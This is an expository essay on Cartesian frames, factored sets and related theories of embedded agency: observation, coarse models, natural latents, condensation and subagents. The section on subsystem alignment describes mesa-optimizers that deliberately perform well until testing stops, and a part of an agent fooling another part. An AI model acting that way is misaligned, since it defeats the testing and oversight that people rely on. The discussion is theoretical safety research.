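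Cartesian frames lead to the same conclusion. The two rows of the payoff table form a Cartesian frame with a heads column and a tails column, provided that each world also includes how the coin landed. To observe the coin, the agent would need a row in which it gets $10,000 on heads and keeps the $100 on tails, but Omega's rule excludes that row.

The definition gives a sufficient condition for safe updating but not a necessary one. If Omega's prediction depends on the agent's plan at all, the agent doesn't observe tails under the definition, even if the prediction is only slightly better than chance. Yet paying is worthwhile only if Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time. Below that, an agent that updates on tails and refuses to pay does the right thing. The definition doesn't distinguish a prediction that is right 50.1% of the time from a perfect one, because orthogonality doesn't measure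 the size of an effect.

### Orthogonality as an assumption

Garrabrant suggests a looser use of orthogonality that might help with such cases, in which an agent could assume it in order to decide, whether or not it is strictly true of the world. An agent that sees a coin land heads might assume that its decision has no effect on worlds where it landed tails. He accepts that this may be only approximately true, but thinks an embedded agent has to work with approximations. An agent smaller than its world can't consider every world it might have been in, so it does need some way to leave most of them out.

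It is hard to know when the approximation is good enough. If the choice does matter when *E* fails, an agent that assumes *E* neglects part of the difference between its options. In counterfactual mugging, it considers half of $100, or $50, and neglects half of $10,000, or $5,000. With a predictor that is right 50.1% of the time, the neglected part shrinks to $10, and the assumption is harmless.

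To find out which case it is in, the agent has to estimate its effect on the worlds it wanted to ignore, which the assumption was supposed to make unnecessary. It might be able to rely on general knowledge instead, for example that the weather doesn't respond to predictions of what people will do. But Garrabrant gives no rule for choosing such assumptions and no bound on the error they cause. He presents the idea only as a possible use of the language of orthogonality.

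### When updating is not safe

Both frameworks define observation counterfactuals, and frames also provide a theorem about them. The frameworks identify conditions under which an agent can update without loss, but they don't determine what it should do when those conditions fail. Updateless decision theory does, but it needs more than a frame contains. A frame provides only the policies in McAllister's formula, as its rows. A factored set can also carry a probability distribution, but it still has no values and no rule for choosing.

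*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* uses a formalism that goes further. Its graphs include the agent's decision rule as a variable separate from the decision. Updateful and updateless theories then differ in whether they take the current observation into account when calculating the expected value of following a rule. The paper can therefore compare what the theories recommend. For example, it concludes that being updateless makes no difference in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because each player makes a single decision without observing anything first.

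The two frameworks do not achieve logical updatelessness. Suppose that Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for $100 because the digit is odd. Before calculating the digit, the agent would have wanted to be someone who pays, just as with the coin. But if the set contains only logically possible worlds, the digit is odd in all of them. The event *E* that the digit is odd is then the whole set, and both conditions for observing it hold trivially because *E* never fails. Under the definition, the agent therefore observes that the digit is odd and may refuse to pay. To get the updateless answer, we would have to add worlds in which the digit is even, and neither framework specifies what else would be true in those worlds or how much weight they should get.

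## Can they help an agent model a world that contains it?

An embedded agent is too small to hold a complete possible world, so it has to think about things like tables and chairs instead of atoms. Demski and Garrabrant expect such an agent to have several models at different levels of detail and to switch to a more accurate one when it needs to. The models may not match and may even contradict each other. This can be harmless, since high-level models are only approximations, but it can also mean that one model needs revising.

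### Dropping detail from a frame

Let *W* be a set of detailed worlds, *V* a set of coarse ones, and *p* a function that takes each detailed world to its coarse version. We turn a frame over *W* into a frame over *V* by replacing every entry *w* in its matrix with *p*(*w*). The rows and columns stay, though some may become duplicates.

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an agent that can ask for chocolate. There is either an orange or an apple, and there may be chocolate too. The agent gets chocolate (*c*) if it asks and there is some, and otherwise it gets the fruit (*o* or *a*). It enjoys chocolate at level 3 and either fruit at level 2. If the worlds record only its enjoyment, the kind of fruit drops out, and four columns collapse into two:

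$$\begin{array}{c|cccc} & \text{orange} & \text{apple} & \text{orange, choc.} & \text{apple, choc.}\\ \hline \text{ask} & o & a & c & c\\ \text{don't ask} & o & a & o & a\end{array}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{fruit only} & \text{fruit, choc.}\\ \hline \text{ask} & 2 & 3\\ \text{don't ask} & 2 & 2\end{array}$$

Going back is harder, because level 2 could mean either fruit. In the theory, the environment chooses the missing detail. That recovers the first frame exactly in this example, because the environment did determine the fruit. If the agent had controlled the missing detail, the environment would wrongly control it in the new frame.

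In *Functors and Coarse Worlds* (2020), Garrabrant proves that coarsening preserves what an agent can ensure and control. If both levels can express a fact, the agent can ensure it at one level exactly when it can at the other. This bears on what the statistician Leonard Savage called the problem of small worlds, which is to find what guarantees that the best act in a simplified decision problem is also best in a more detailed one. An act that guarantees a coarse outcome also guarantees it in the detailed frame, but which act is best may depend on details that the coarse worlds leave out. If the agent liked apples more than chocolate, a model that rated both fruits at 2 would still lead it to ask for chocolate.

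### Primes and heat

Coarsening can change what an agent observes. In Garrabrant's example, an AI receives a number and must say whether it is prime. It can compute the answer, which makes it hot, or answer without thinking and stay cool. It can also waste energy for no reason and then give a fixed answer. Each world has three letters, for whether the number is prime (P) or not (N), whether the answer is accurate (A) or inaccurate (I), and whether the AI ends up hot (H) or cool (C):

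$$\begin{array}{l|cc} & \text{prime} & \text{not prime}\\ \hline \text{compute, answer correctly} & PAH & NAH\\ \text{compute, answer incorrectly} & PIH & NIH\\ \text{say "prime" without thinking} & PAC & NIC\\ \text{say "not prime" without thinking} & PIC & NAC\\ \text{waste energy, say "prime"} & PAH & NIH\\ \text{waste energy, say "not prime"} & PIH & NAH\end{array}$$

To observe whether the number is prime, the AI needs every policy that depends on this fact. One such policy combines the two options that involve no thinking, saying "prime" if the number is prime and "not prime" if it isn't. Its row would have to be PAC, NAC. No such row exists, because the AI can't be right in both cases and stay cool, so primality isn't observable.

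Without the third letter, the last two rows duplicate the two above them, and the remaining four contain every combination of a right or wrong answer for each kind of number. Primality is then observable, as rain is in the four-row umbrella frame.

The change works in only one direction. Garrabrant proves that a fact observable in the detailed frame is also observable in the coarse frame, provided the coarse worlds can still express it. This holds because a policy that works in full detail still works when we ignore some of the detail.

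The two cool options make primality unobservable when heat is included. If we delete them, the remaining four rows again contain every combination, and primality becomes observable. An AI that always runs hot therefore observes primality at both levels, but loses the observation in the detailed frame when it gains the ability to stay cool.

Garrabrant concludes that what an agent can observe depends on the level of description as well as on the agent and the fact. This matters for embedded agents because their thinking is a physical process inside the world. In a fully detailed description, looking at a fact and responding to it leaves traces that ignoring it would not. An agent that could also have ignored the fact therefore can't observe it at that level. It can observe the fact only relative to a description coarse enough to leave out those traces. Frames thus define a change of level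 and also show that an ordinary notion of observation requires one.

### Particles and their average

The trouble that causal graphs have with exact copies of a variable also arises between levels of description. Garrabrant and colleagues take a list of quantities *X* = (*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ), their mean *Y*, and an effect of the mean, *Z* = *Y* + *N*, where *N* is independent noise. For example, *X* could be the energies of the particles in a gas, *Y* its temperature (in suitable units), and *Z* the reading of an imperfect thermometer. Then:

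$$X\perp Z\mid Y\qquad\qquad Y\perp Z\mid X\qquad\qquad Z\not\perp (X,Y)$$

The reading depends on the gas, but once we know the temperature, we learn nothing more about the reading from the individual particles. We also learn nothing more from the temperature if we already know all the particles, because we can calculate it from them.

As with the copies, no causal graph matches all three facts, because under d-separation the first two would imply that the third is false. The obvious graph, with an arrow from *X* to *Y* and another from *Y* to *Z*, gets the first fact right. It gets the second wrong because the arrow from *Y* to *Z* still connects them when *X* is known.

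Histories get all three right. Take just two particles, each with energy 0 or 1, and let the factors be *X*₁, *X*₂ and *N*.

- Given *X*, the mean is certain. Its history is then empty, so it is orthogonal to the reading.
- Given that the mean is one half, the energies are either (0, 1) or (1, 0), and the history of *X* is {*X*₁, *X*₂}. The reading now depends only on the noise, so its history is {*N*}. The two histories don't overlap. If the mean is 0 or 1 instead, *X* is certain and has an empty history.
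- Given nothing, the history of the reading contains all three factors and overlaps with the history of *X*.

By the fundamental theorem, the two orthogonality facts hold as independences in every distribution where the factors are independent. The list and its mean have the same history, so they count as simultaneous, and both come strictly before the reading. This fits the idea that a gas has its particles and its temperature at the same time.

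Other researchers build a separate causal model for each level of description and define transformations between the models. Garrabrant and colleagues suspect that separate models are necessary only because one graph can't hold variables that determine each other. A factored set can include such variables in one model, which is progress on multi-level models.

### Colours, numbers, grue and bleen

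Every partition of a set is a possible concept, so a single set contains a great many. Rohin Shah gives the example of six items on a menu: chai, caesar salad, lasagna, lava cake, sprite and strawberry sorbet. We can factor this set by type of food and temperature, or by first letter and number of words. Both factorizations are valid. The first is more useful if we want to know whether something needs a glass, but we can't tell that from the set alone.

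Garrabrant thinks that probabilities can help. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. Someone could instead describe it with two stranger concepts, "bleen" (a blue 0 or a green 1) and "grue" (a green 0 or a blue 1). Knowing the symbol's number and whether it is bleen or grue identifies it as fully as knowing its number and color. In these terms, color is the strange concept, because blue means "bleen and 0, or grue and 1".

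If the symbol is blue with probability 0.7 and a 1 with probability 0.8, it is bleen with probability 0.38. If number were independent of being bleen, a bleen 1 would have probability 0.8 × 0.38, or about 0.30, but its actual probability is 0.24. Color and bleen aren't independent either. Only color and number are independent, so in every factored set that fits these facts, both come strictly before the question of whether the symbol is grue or bleen. In this sense color and number are more basic, and we compute "grue" from them.

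As with the fair coins, the asymmetry disappears if blue and green are equally likely.

The concept an agent needs isn't always a basic one. The energy of a single particle comes strictly before the temperature, because its history contains only one factor, while the temperature's history contains all of them. A test for basic concepts therefore favors atoms over chairs. Garrabrant says only that being basic seems to be part of what makes a concept good.

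### Which details can the agent ignore?

Garrabrant has another suggestion that favors high-level concepts. If *X* is a complicated structure and *W* is what the agent cares about, a simpler structure *Y* is a good abstraction of *X* if it screens off *X* from *W*:

$$X\perp W\mid Y$$

An agent that thinks only about *Y* then misses nothing in *X* that matters to it. If the agent cares about the thermometer, temperature is a good abstraction of the particles. Garrabrant adds that *W* could cover only what the agent cares about in a particular context, so the agent might use one abstraction for cooking and another for chemistry. He calls all this very vague and rough.

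The condition doesn't select a level of description by itself. The full list of particle energies also satisfies it, and so do the subtotals for the two halves of the gas. We could ask for the coarsest description that satisfies it, which here is the mean. But an agent with little computing power may prefer an even coarser description, such as "hot" or "cold", that loses only a little information, and orthogonality can't measure that loss.

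To check the condition, someone also has to know how *X*, *Y* and *W* depend on the factors. An embedded agent uses coarse models because it can't work with the detailed one.

### Models that disagree, and values that lose their object

In both frameworks a coarse description is a function of the detailed one, so the two can never conflict. Real models of the same system can conflict. Armstrong's *"Generalised" models* lists several models of a gas: the ideal gas law, van der Waals's law, bouncing atoms and quantum mechanics. We could map each world of bouncing atoms to its pressure, volume and temperature, but for a dense gas these values would break the ideal gas law, so the atomic world would correspond to no world that the law allows. An agent may still be right to use the law, but neither framework defines a coarse model that is only approximately correct.

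Armstrong's generalised models include probabilities and connect models through relations, which are more flexible than functions. He has worked out how to translate Cartesian frames into this formalism. Each cell of the matrix gets a positive probability, and a coarse world that replaces several detailed ones gets their total probability. Many distributions fit the same frame, so the probabilities are an extra input. The translation covers maps that keep the worlds fixed or merge them, but it leaves out models that contradict each other.

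Values raise the same difficulty. In an ontological crisis, an agent finds that things it values have no place in a better model of the world. Demski and Garrabrant think people are protected from this because everything they value exists only in high-level models. Our knowledge of physics can change radically while our values stay the same, because we never defined them in terms of physics.

We can express this with maps between worlds. Let *V* be a set of high-level worlds, with friends and houses in them, and let *u* be a function that assigns each one a value. The agent's old physics has a set *W* of detailed worlds and a map *p* from *W* to *V*. Its new physics has a different set *W*′ and a map *p*′ from *W*′ to *V*. The agent used to value a detailed world *w* at *u*(*p*(*w*)), and it now values a detailed world *w*′ at *u*(*p*′(*w*′)). It has kept its values because *u* is unchanged.

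This works only if *p*′ exists and *V* stays the same. Demski and Garrabrant also want to know what happens to values when the high level itself shifts radically. Armstrong's slides give the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences he describes as strong but underdefined. After Yugoslavia broke up, the categories that defined this person's loyalties no longer fit together. A map could carry the old values over if someone first decided what "Yugoslav" should now mean, but the whole problem is how to make that decision. The frameworks can describe a change of ontology that goes smoothly, but they don't help with a real ontological crisis.

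### When two agents share their concepts

Later work has made more progress on translating between models, using ordinary random variables instead of frames or factored sets. One approach is John Wentworth's theory of natural latents. A latent variable is a hidden quantity that someone introduces to explain what they observe. According to *Natural Latents* (2025), a variable Λ is an exact natural latent over two observations *X*₁ and *X*₂ if we can calculate it from either one, and if the observations are independent once we know it:

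$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)\qquad\qquad X_1\perp X_2\mid\Lambda$$

The second bit is a natural latent over the two overlapping pairs of bits, because the pairs are orthogonal given that bit and each pair contains it. The mean of the particles makes the particles and the thermometer independent, but it isn't a natural latent over them because we can't calculate it from a noisy reading.

Any two natural latents over the same observations carry the same information. Suppose Λ and Λ′ are both natural. Λ′ can be calculated from *X*₁ alone or from *X*₂ alone. Since *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ, Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ, so it is constant once Λ is fixed. Λ therefore determines Λ′, and by the same argument Λ′ determines Λ. Two agents with different models of how the world works can then translate exactly between their natural latents.

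Natural latents don't always exist, and the interesting ones are usually approximate. For instance, either half of a large tank of gas gives a good but imperfect estimate of the whole tank's temperature.

Sam Eisenstat, who also worked on factored sets with Garrabrant, has a more general theory called condensation. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains it with an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook that has a tag for any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so the equations should go in a separate notebook with both tags. Otherwise the clerk would fetch them twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects.

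In the probabilistic version, the notebooks are latent variables and entropy *H*, the average information in bits, replaces the amount of text. For any set of questions,

$$\sum_{\text{notebooks fetched}}H(\text{notebook}\mid\text{notebooks with its tags and more})\ \ge\ H(\text{answers})$$

A condensation is perfect if the two sides are equal for every set of questions. Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same variables correspond. A notebook, together with every notebook that has all of its tags and more, contains exactly the same information as the matching collection in the other condensation. A similar result holds approximately for nearly perfect condensations.

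*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) applies condensation to 36 points in a plane, which form four clusters in two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones does perfectly if we ask about all 36 at once. But if we ask only about a late point, we have to fetch everything before it. A model with separate variables for the cluster centers, the group centers and the shared shape of the clusters does much better on small sets of points. It isn't perfect, because a single point only roughly reveals the center of its cluster. Gillen and Chiang also show that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of the agreement between condensations.

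Condensation suits an agent with several levels of description, because the agent can look up only the parts it needs. *Condensation and relevance* (2026) calls this "local relevance". But the theory covers only the effort of fetching information, not the computation needed to use it, which is a serious omission for an embedded agent. Demski also notes that some sets of variables have no condensation that is even approximately perfect.

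It is also unclear how often the agreement theorem applies to interesting data. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, constructs a case from dice with unknown biases, where each observation can be the sum of two rolls, and asks for less artificial examples. He expects trouble when levels of description are close together. For example, we may not need to look at any particular branch to recognize the rough shape of a tree, but this is less clear if the branch is a large part of the tree.

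Suppose two people summarize the same random walk, which goes up or down by one at every step, by recording its position at different times. Their variables don't match one to one, but a few of one person's records are enough to estimate each of the other's fairly well. Eisenstat asks whether this weaker correspondence is the best we can hope for.

These results come closer to a theory of translation than anything in frames or factored sets, but they assume that both agents assign the same probabilities to the variables they describe. When an agent has just discovered that its old model made false predictions, its old and new models don't agree on those probabilities, so it can't use the theorems to decide which of its old concepts to keep.

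### The agent in its own model

Naturalized induction is the problem of learning models of the world that include oneself. AIXI's candidate worlds have a slot for the agent, which fits a physical world poorly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an alternative in which an agent has knowledge of itself from introspection, hypotheses about the universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. Connecting them is difficult because thoughts and physical objects seem to be different kinds of thing. Demski and Garrabrant also wonder whether this is the right structure, since it isn't how we imagine babies learning.

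The worlds in a Cartesian frame can include the agent. In the primality example, the AI's temperature is part of the world, and the worlds could record its thoughts as well. The matrix links each option to such worlds, so it provides part of a bridging hypothesis. But it covers only what follows from a choice, not what the agent would experience in a particular world. Factored sets go a little further in removing the separate slot for the agent, because the agent is just one partition among many. Both frameworks can represent a world that contains the agent, but neither has an inductive rule for weighting hypotheses as evidence comes in.

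Anthropic reasoning concerns what an agent should conclude from its existence and the number of its copies. The meteor frame is relevant because it includes a world where the agent was never born. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* points out that the agent can't ensure its own existence, but can ensure that it has an umbrella if there is no meteor. The agent also counts as observing whether the meteor strikes, so it can ignore the meteor when deciding about the umbrella. This is a modest advance, because a textbook agent that receives observations at every step has no natural way to represent a world where it never existed.

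Without probabilities, though, the frame can't help an agent estimate how common such meteors are, given that it has survived. Adding probabilities for the columns isn't enough when the agent may have copies. Suppose a fair coin creates one agent if it lands heads and two identical agents if it lands tails. Without knowing the result, each agent can buy a ticket for 60 cents that is worth a dollar if the coin landed tails.

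$$\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{heads} & \text{tails}\\ \hline \text{buy} & \text{one agent loses 60¢} & \text{two agents gain 40¢ each}\\ \text{don't buy} & \text{nothing} & \text{nothing}\end{array}$$

If the agents care about their total money, buying gains 10 cents on average, but if they care about the average amount per agent, it loses 10 cents. The frame and the coin's probabilities are the same in both cases, so they don't determine how much weight the second copy should have.

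## Can they keep an agent's parts from working against it?

Thinking isn't a single basic act, so an intelligent agent must be made of parts that aren't intelligent themselves. Demski and Garrabrant warn that such an agent may have adversaries inside it as well as outside. They imagine an agent with two subsystems, one that tries to form accurate beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second becomes much more capable, it may try to fool the first.

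A design is robust to relative scale if it doesn't depend on its parts being about equally capable. Some machine-learning systems, such as generative adversarial networks, lack this property. They train two networks against each other, and training can fail if one gets so strong that the other can no longer learn. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent shouldn't count on outsmarting its own parts without a strong explanation of why it always can.

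### Where hostile parts come from

Some parts have goals because a designer gave them goals. An agent that builds houses may create a subsystem for the stairs. That subsystem should care about stairs only as part of a house, but giving it the whole goal of building a house would create a second house-builder inside the first. It is also hard to reward a subsystem for doing a task without rewarding it for merely convincing the rest of the agent that it has done the task.

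Other parts come from search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced "mesa-optimization" for the case where a learned model, such as a neural network, is itself an optimizer. A search for something that makes pizza might find an optimizer that enjoys kneading dough. Its goal must have helped with pizza in the examples the search checked, but in new situations it may lead to something other than pizza. In a real case, evolution selected for reproduction and produced people who want many other things.

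A mesa-optimizer that understands its situation may deliberately perform well until testing stops. Demski and Garrabrant use a simple problem to show how little testing can rule out. Suppose we want a program that only prints 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Among programs of length *L* that eventually print a 0, the longest running time before the first 0 grows faster than any computable function of *L*, so no computable testing schedule is long enough for every length. The average time also grows faster than any computable function, because there are only exponentially many programs to average over. Reading the code would make the problem easy, but we often can't understand what machine learning produces.

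The four items that Demski and Garrabrant list under subsystem alignment ask for ways to prevent, detect or align such parts.

### One agent inside another

Cartesian frames provide a definition of a subagent. Garrabrant wanted it to cover both a football player's relation to the team and an agent's relation to its earlier self, before it made a commitment. Early drafts of the 2019 survey had "subagent" in the titles of the parts on subsystem alignment and robust delegation.

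Let *D* = (*B*, *F*, ⋆) be the team's frame, where *B* contains everything the team could do and *F* covers the other team, the referee and the field. Inside the team there is a smaller game, *Z* = (*A*, *X*, ⋄). The player chooses *a* from *A*, the teammates determine *x* in *X*, and the result *a* ⋄ *x* is what the team does. The team's action then meets the outside world:

$$a\bullet(x,f)=(a\diamond x)\star f$$

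This gives the player's own frame, with a column for each pair (*x*, *f*). A frame *C* is a subagent of *D*, written *C* ◁ *D*, if some game *Z* produces a frame equivalent to *C* in this way. Garrabrant calls this the currying definition, after the mathematical technique of splitting a function of several inputs into steps.

He gives two other definitions. The covering definition requires every column *e* of *C* to equal *h*(*f*) for some morphism (*g*, *h*) from *C* to *D* and some column *f* of *D*. The categorical definition uses the frame ⊥, which has one column and a row for every world, so its agent picks the world. It requires every morphism from *C* to ⊥ to be the composition of a morphism from *C* to *D* followed by one from *D* to ⊥.

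Garrabrant proves that all three definitions agree. The covering and categorical definitions match because the morphisms from *C* to ⊥ correspond exactly to the columns of *C*. To get from the covering definition to the game, let *X* be the set of all morphisms from *C* to *D*, and let *a* ⋄ (*g*, *h*) = *g*(*a*). Each morphism then acts as one way for the teammates to behave. The combined frame has these entries:

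$$g(a)\star f=a\cdot h(f)$$

They are the entries of column *h*(*f*) in *C*. The covering condition guarantees every column of *C* appears, so the combined frame differs from *C* only by duplicate columns. Conversely, each *x* in the game *Z* gives a morphism from the player's frame to the team's, and together these morphisms cover all the player's columns.

### Fewer options or coarser options

The four-row umbrella frame has two different kinds of subagent. If the agent commits to ignoring the weather, it loses the two rows that depend on rain, and the two-row frame remains. Garrabrant calls this smaller frame an additive subagent, because adding options back restores the original agent. The subagent faces the same environment with fewer options.

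The member who decides only what to do in rain is a multiplicative subagent. Its options are coarser than the whole agent's because they don't specify what the agent will do in sun. In general, suppose a function assigns a world to each triple (*x*, *y*, *z*), where *x* is the member's choice, *y* is the teammate's and *z* is the environment's. The team's frame has a row for each pair (*x*, *y*) and a column for each *z*. In the member's frame, *y* moves into the environment, so there is a row for each *x* and a column for each pair (*y*, *z*). Garrabrant and colleagues call this move externalizing.

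Subagent relations can nest and overlap. For example, a personal assistant may be a subagent of both a company and its sales department, but not of its finance department. Cartesian frames can describe the assistant, the sales department and the company each as an agent, and relate the descriptions exactly. An ordinary game can't treat all three as agents at once, because it has a fixed list of separate players.

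Two theorems break these relations into simpler steps.

**First decomposition theorem.** *C*₀ is a subagent of *C*₁ if and only if there is a frame *C*₂ such that *C*₀ is a multiplicative subagent of *C*₂ and *C*₂ is an additive subagent of *C*₁.

Garrabrant illustrates the theorem with children deciding between baseball and football. If they choose football, that commitment makes the group an additive subagent of the undecided group. Alice, as a football player, is a multiplicative subagent of the football team. The theorem guarantees that every case of subagency splits into a commitment followed by membership of a team, though the split may be less natural than it is here. The proof deletes every option of the larger agent that never occurs in the game *Z*. The smaller agent is then a member of a team with exactly the remaining options.

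By the second decomposition theorem, there is a morphism from *C*₀ to *C*₁ if and only if we can delete columns from *C*₀ and rows from *C*₁ so that the resulting frames are equivalent.

For the driver who discovers a country road, deleting that road from the larger frame is enough. In general, the theorem splits a comparison of two agents into an assumption about the first agent's environment and a commitment by the second agent.

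### Alice and Bob

In another of Garrabrant's examples, Alice can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide. Bob is part of her environment, so her frame has a column for each choice he might make. If we treat Alice and Bob as a single agent, their discussion happens inside that agent, which simply picks a dessert:

$$\text{Alice}=\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{Bob: cake} & \text{Bob: pie}\\ \hline \text{cake} & \text{cake} & \text{cake}\\ \text{pie} & \text{pie} & \text{pie}\\ \text{ask Bob} & \text{cake} & \text{pie}\end{array}\qquad \text{the pair}=\begin{array}{c|c} & \\ \hline \text{cake} & \text{cake}\\ \text{pie} & \text{pie}\end{array}$$

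Alice is a subagent of the pair because her choice and Bob's together determine what the pair does. If she commits to not asking Bob, her third row disappears and her two columns become identical. Merging those columns produces the pair's frame, so the pair is also a subagent of Alice. Each frame is a subagent of the other, but they aren't equivalent, because merging duplicates can't reduce Alice's three rows to two.

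The subagent relation doesn't always tell us which agent is the part and which is the whole, and it doesn't require the parts to cooperate. Every frame is a subagent of ⊥, whose agent picks the world directly, so two chess opponents are both subagents of the same imaginary agent. The formal definition of a team even covers the two opponents, in a frame with a row for each pair of their strategies.

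### The same structure with three factors

A single frame corresponds to a factored set with two factors. When one frame is a multiplicative subagent of another, Garrabrant says we can build a model with three factors. The first factor represents the subagent, the first and second together represent the larger agent, and the third represents the larger agent's environment.

The umbrella model already has this form. Its factors are the plan for rain, the plan for sun and the weather. The first factor represents the member who decides for rain, and the common refinement of the first two represents the woman as a whole. The member's history contains only the plan for rain, while the woman's contains both plans, so the member's choice is strictly before hers. Alice's example lacked this order between part and whole.

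The model also makes the two members' choices orthogonal. This suits two plans that someone makes separately, but it would poorly describe two subsystems that learned from the same data. We could add a factor for what they share, as in the prisoner's dilemma between similar players. Their choices could then be correlated, but the model still wouldn't record whether the correlation helps or harms the whole.

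### Which parts does the agent have to trust?

Garrabrant and colleagues list questions that philosophers can ask using their framework: whether the members of a group share its values, how much misaligned members can damage its ability to act successfully, and which members are most important to keep aligned. They leave all three open, but the definitions allow a partial answer to the last one.

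We can move the part of the agent we don't trust into the environment. Anything the rest of the agent can still ensure will hold no matter how that part behaves. In the umbrella example, suppose we distrust the member who decides for sun. The member who decides for rain can still ensure that the agent stays dry, by taking the umbrella if it rains, but can't ensure that the umbrella matches the weather, because the other member may take it on a sunny day. If we instead distrust the member who decides for rain, the other member can't ensure that the agent stays dry.

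This test needs no information about anyone's goals, but it needs a complete matrix, including everything the distrusted part could do. Suppose the member who decides for sun learns how to break the umbrella before it rains. The old matrix has no column for this, so its guarantee of staying dry fails. An agent faces the same danger when one of its parts becomes unexpectedly capable. With a mesa-optimizer that nobody designed, we may not even know there is a separate part to move into the environment.

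The test is also very pessimistic, since it treats a helpful part the same as a hostile one. Suppose Bob knows which dessert is fresh. Alice should let him choose if he wants her to enjoy her dessert, but not if he wants her to have the stale one. Her matrix is the same in both cases. Alignment is a relation between goals, and frames contain no goals, so the theory can't determine whether a part is aligned. It also has no model of learning or search, so it can't predict whether a search will produce an adversary. Frames provide terms for describing the four items under subsystem alignment, but they don't solve any of them.

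Garrabrant claims little more than this. In *Time in Cartesian Frames*, he calls frames a significant step forward in talking about agents inside other agents, and says it wouldn't surprise him if they helped with "fixing our ontology around subsystem alignment", where "ontology" means the basic concepts people use to state the problem. He also suggests adding utilities to the theory.

A reader replied that frames might help distinguish goals about the world from goals about an agent's own inputs, but wasn't sure they could. This matters for the stair-building subsystem, which should want stairs and not just a report that there are stairs. If the worlds include both the stairs and the report, the two correspond to different partitions of the worlds, but nothing in a frame determines which partition the subsystem cares about.

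### Theories in which the parts have goals

Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, argues that the field still lacks a good mathematical theory of agents made of other agents. He wants one that uses the same kind of object at every level, so that a company and its employees are both agents in the same sense. It should also let each level have its own beliefs, and goals about the other levels, such as a company's wish for more loyal employees. Ideally, it could also express what it means for the whole to be kind to its parts. Frames meet the first requirement, since the company and the employee are each the agent of some frame. They don't meet the others because they don't include beliefs or goals.

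A reviewer of Kulveit's post sketched a toy model that comes close to adding preferences to frames. It has a set of decisions, a set of possible worlds and a known process that turns a decision and a world into an outcome. An agent's decision shows intent if it is the single best choice for some combination of beliefs and utilities. We can apply the same test to a group by treating its members' decisions as one joint decision.

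Suppose two agents can each choose heads, tails or a fair coin toss, and both toss. Each may have intent, because it may want to avoid matching the other and believe the other would match any fixed choice. But the pair has no collective intent, because its tosses produce four equally likely results, and their average value can't exceed the value of the best one, which the pair could have chosen directly.

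A group can have collective intent even if its members don't get along. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma defect, their joint decision is uniquely optimal for a utility function that values only mutual defection, so the pair passes the test even though both players would have preferred mutual cooperation. The reviewer called the model extremely simplistic and thought a full theory would need much more machinery.

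Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, go further by giving every agent a preference from the start. An agent is a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, and it values each outcome at the logarithm of the probability it assigns. To combine agents *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ with weights β₁, …, βₙ that add up to one, we multiply their probabilities:

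$$P(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

Here *Z* is a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A member gains from joining if its average value under the combined distribution *P* is higher than under its own distribution *P*ᵢ.

For example, suppose two members each give pizza a probability of 0.9. One gives soup 0.08 and salad 0.02, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the whole gives pizza about 0.918 and soup and salad about 0.041 each. Each member's average value rises from about −0.375 to −0.360, using natural logarithms. Both gain because the whole gives a higher probability to pizza, which they both favor, than either member does alone.

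This can't happen with only two outcomes. Suppose the members give pizza probabilities *p* and *q*, with *p* less than *q*. The combined probability lies between them, so it is higher than the first member's and lower than the second's. The first member gains from a higher chance of pizza only if *p* is above one half, and the second gains from a lower chance only if *q* is below one half. These conditions can't both hold when *p* is less than *q*. Lee and colleagues also prove that members can't all gain if the whole simply averages their probabilities, which amounts to choosing one member at random to decide.

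Some of their other theorems show that for certain sets of agents, every choice of positive weights leaves at least one member worse off. They also show that when an agent gains from joining a group, its parts may still lose, even if those parts combine exactly into that agent.

Lee and colleagues also consider giving more weight to a well-behaved part while barely changing the behavior of the whole. If no part that agrees with the well-behaved one loses weight, some part that opposes it must gain weight. They suggest this may explain why training a language model to be helpful can make the opposite behavior easier to elicit.

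The theory can express conflict between parts, which frames can't, but it assumes that an agent wants whatever it considers likely. That assumption fits a language model that picks its next word from a distribution better than it fits someone who expects rain and hopes for sun. The theory also doesn't identify the parts of a real system. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be split into any number of different members, and they say the members need not match any circuit or persona inside a trained network. Someone who knows only how a system behaves therefore can't use the theory to tell whether it contains a hostile part.

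## Can they tell an agent how to trust its later self or a successor?

An agent's later self can also work against it, and the agent can't inspect a self that doesn't exist yet. Demski and Garrabrant treat trusting one's later self and building a smarter successor as the same problem, since both are parts of the world that Emmy's present choices affect. The two look different only to an agent that stands outside its world. Emmy needs the same kind of assurance whether she wants to keep her own goals for decades or build something that shares them.

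### What the earlier self needs

An agent has to trust its later self or successor without knowing what it will do. A driver may plan her route before visiting a new city and trust her later self to work out the individual steps, which is a simple case of Vingean reflection. Standard Bayesian decision theory can't represent this kind of trust because it assumes that agents know everything that follows from their beliefs. Such an agent can't know that its later self will choose rationally without also knowing what it will choose.

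An agent can also trust its later self too easily. It may put off a task forever if it has no reason for that trust, since it can always do the task tomorrow. If it trusts its later self because it trusts its own proofs, it runs into the Löbian obstacle, which makes it inconsistent. A solution to the tiling problem would let each self rely on the next without either failure.

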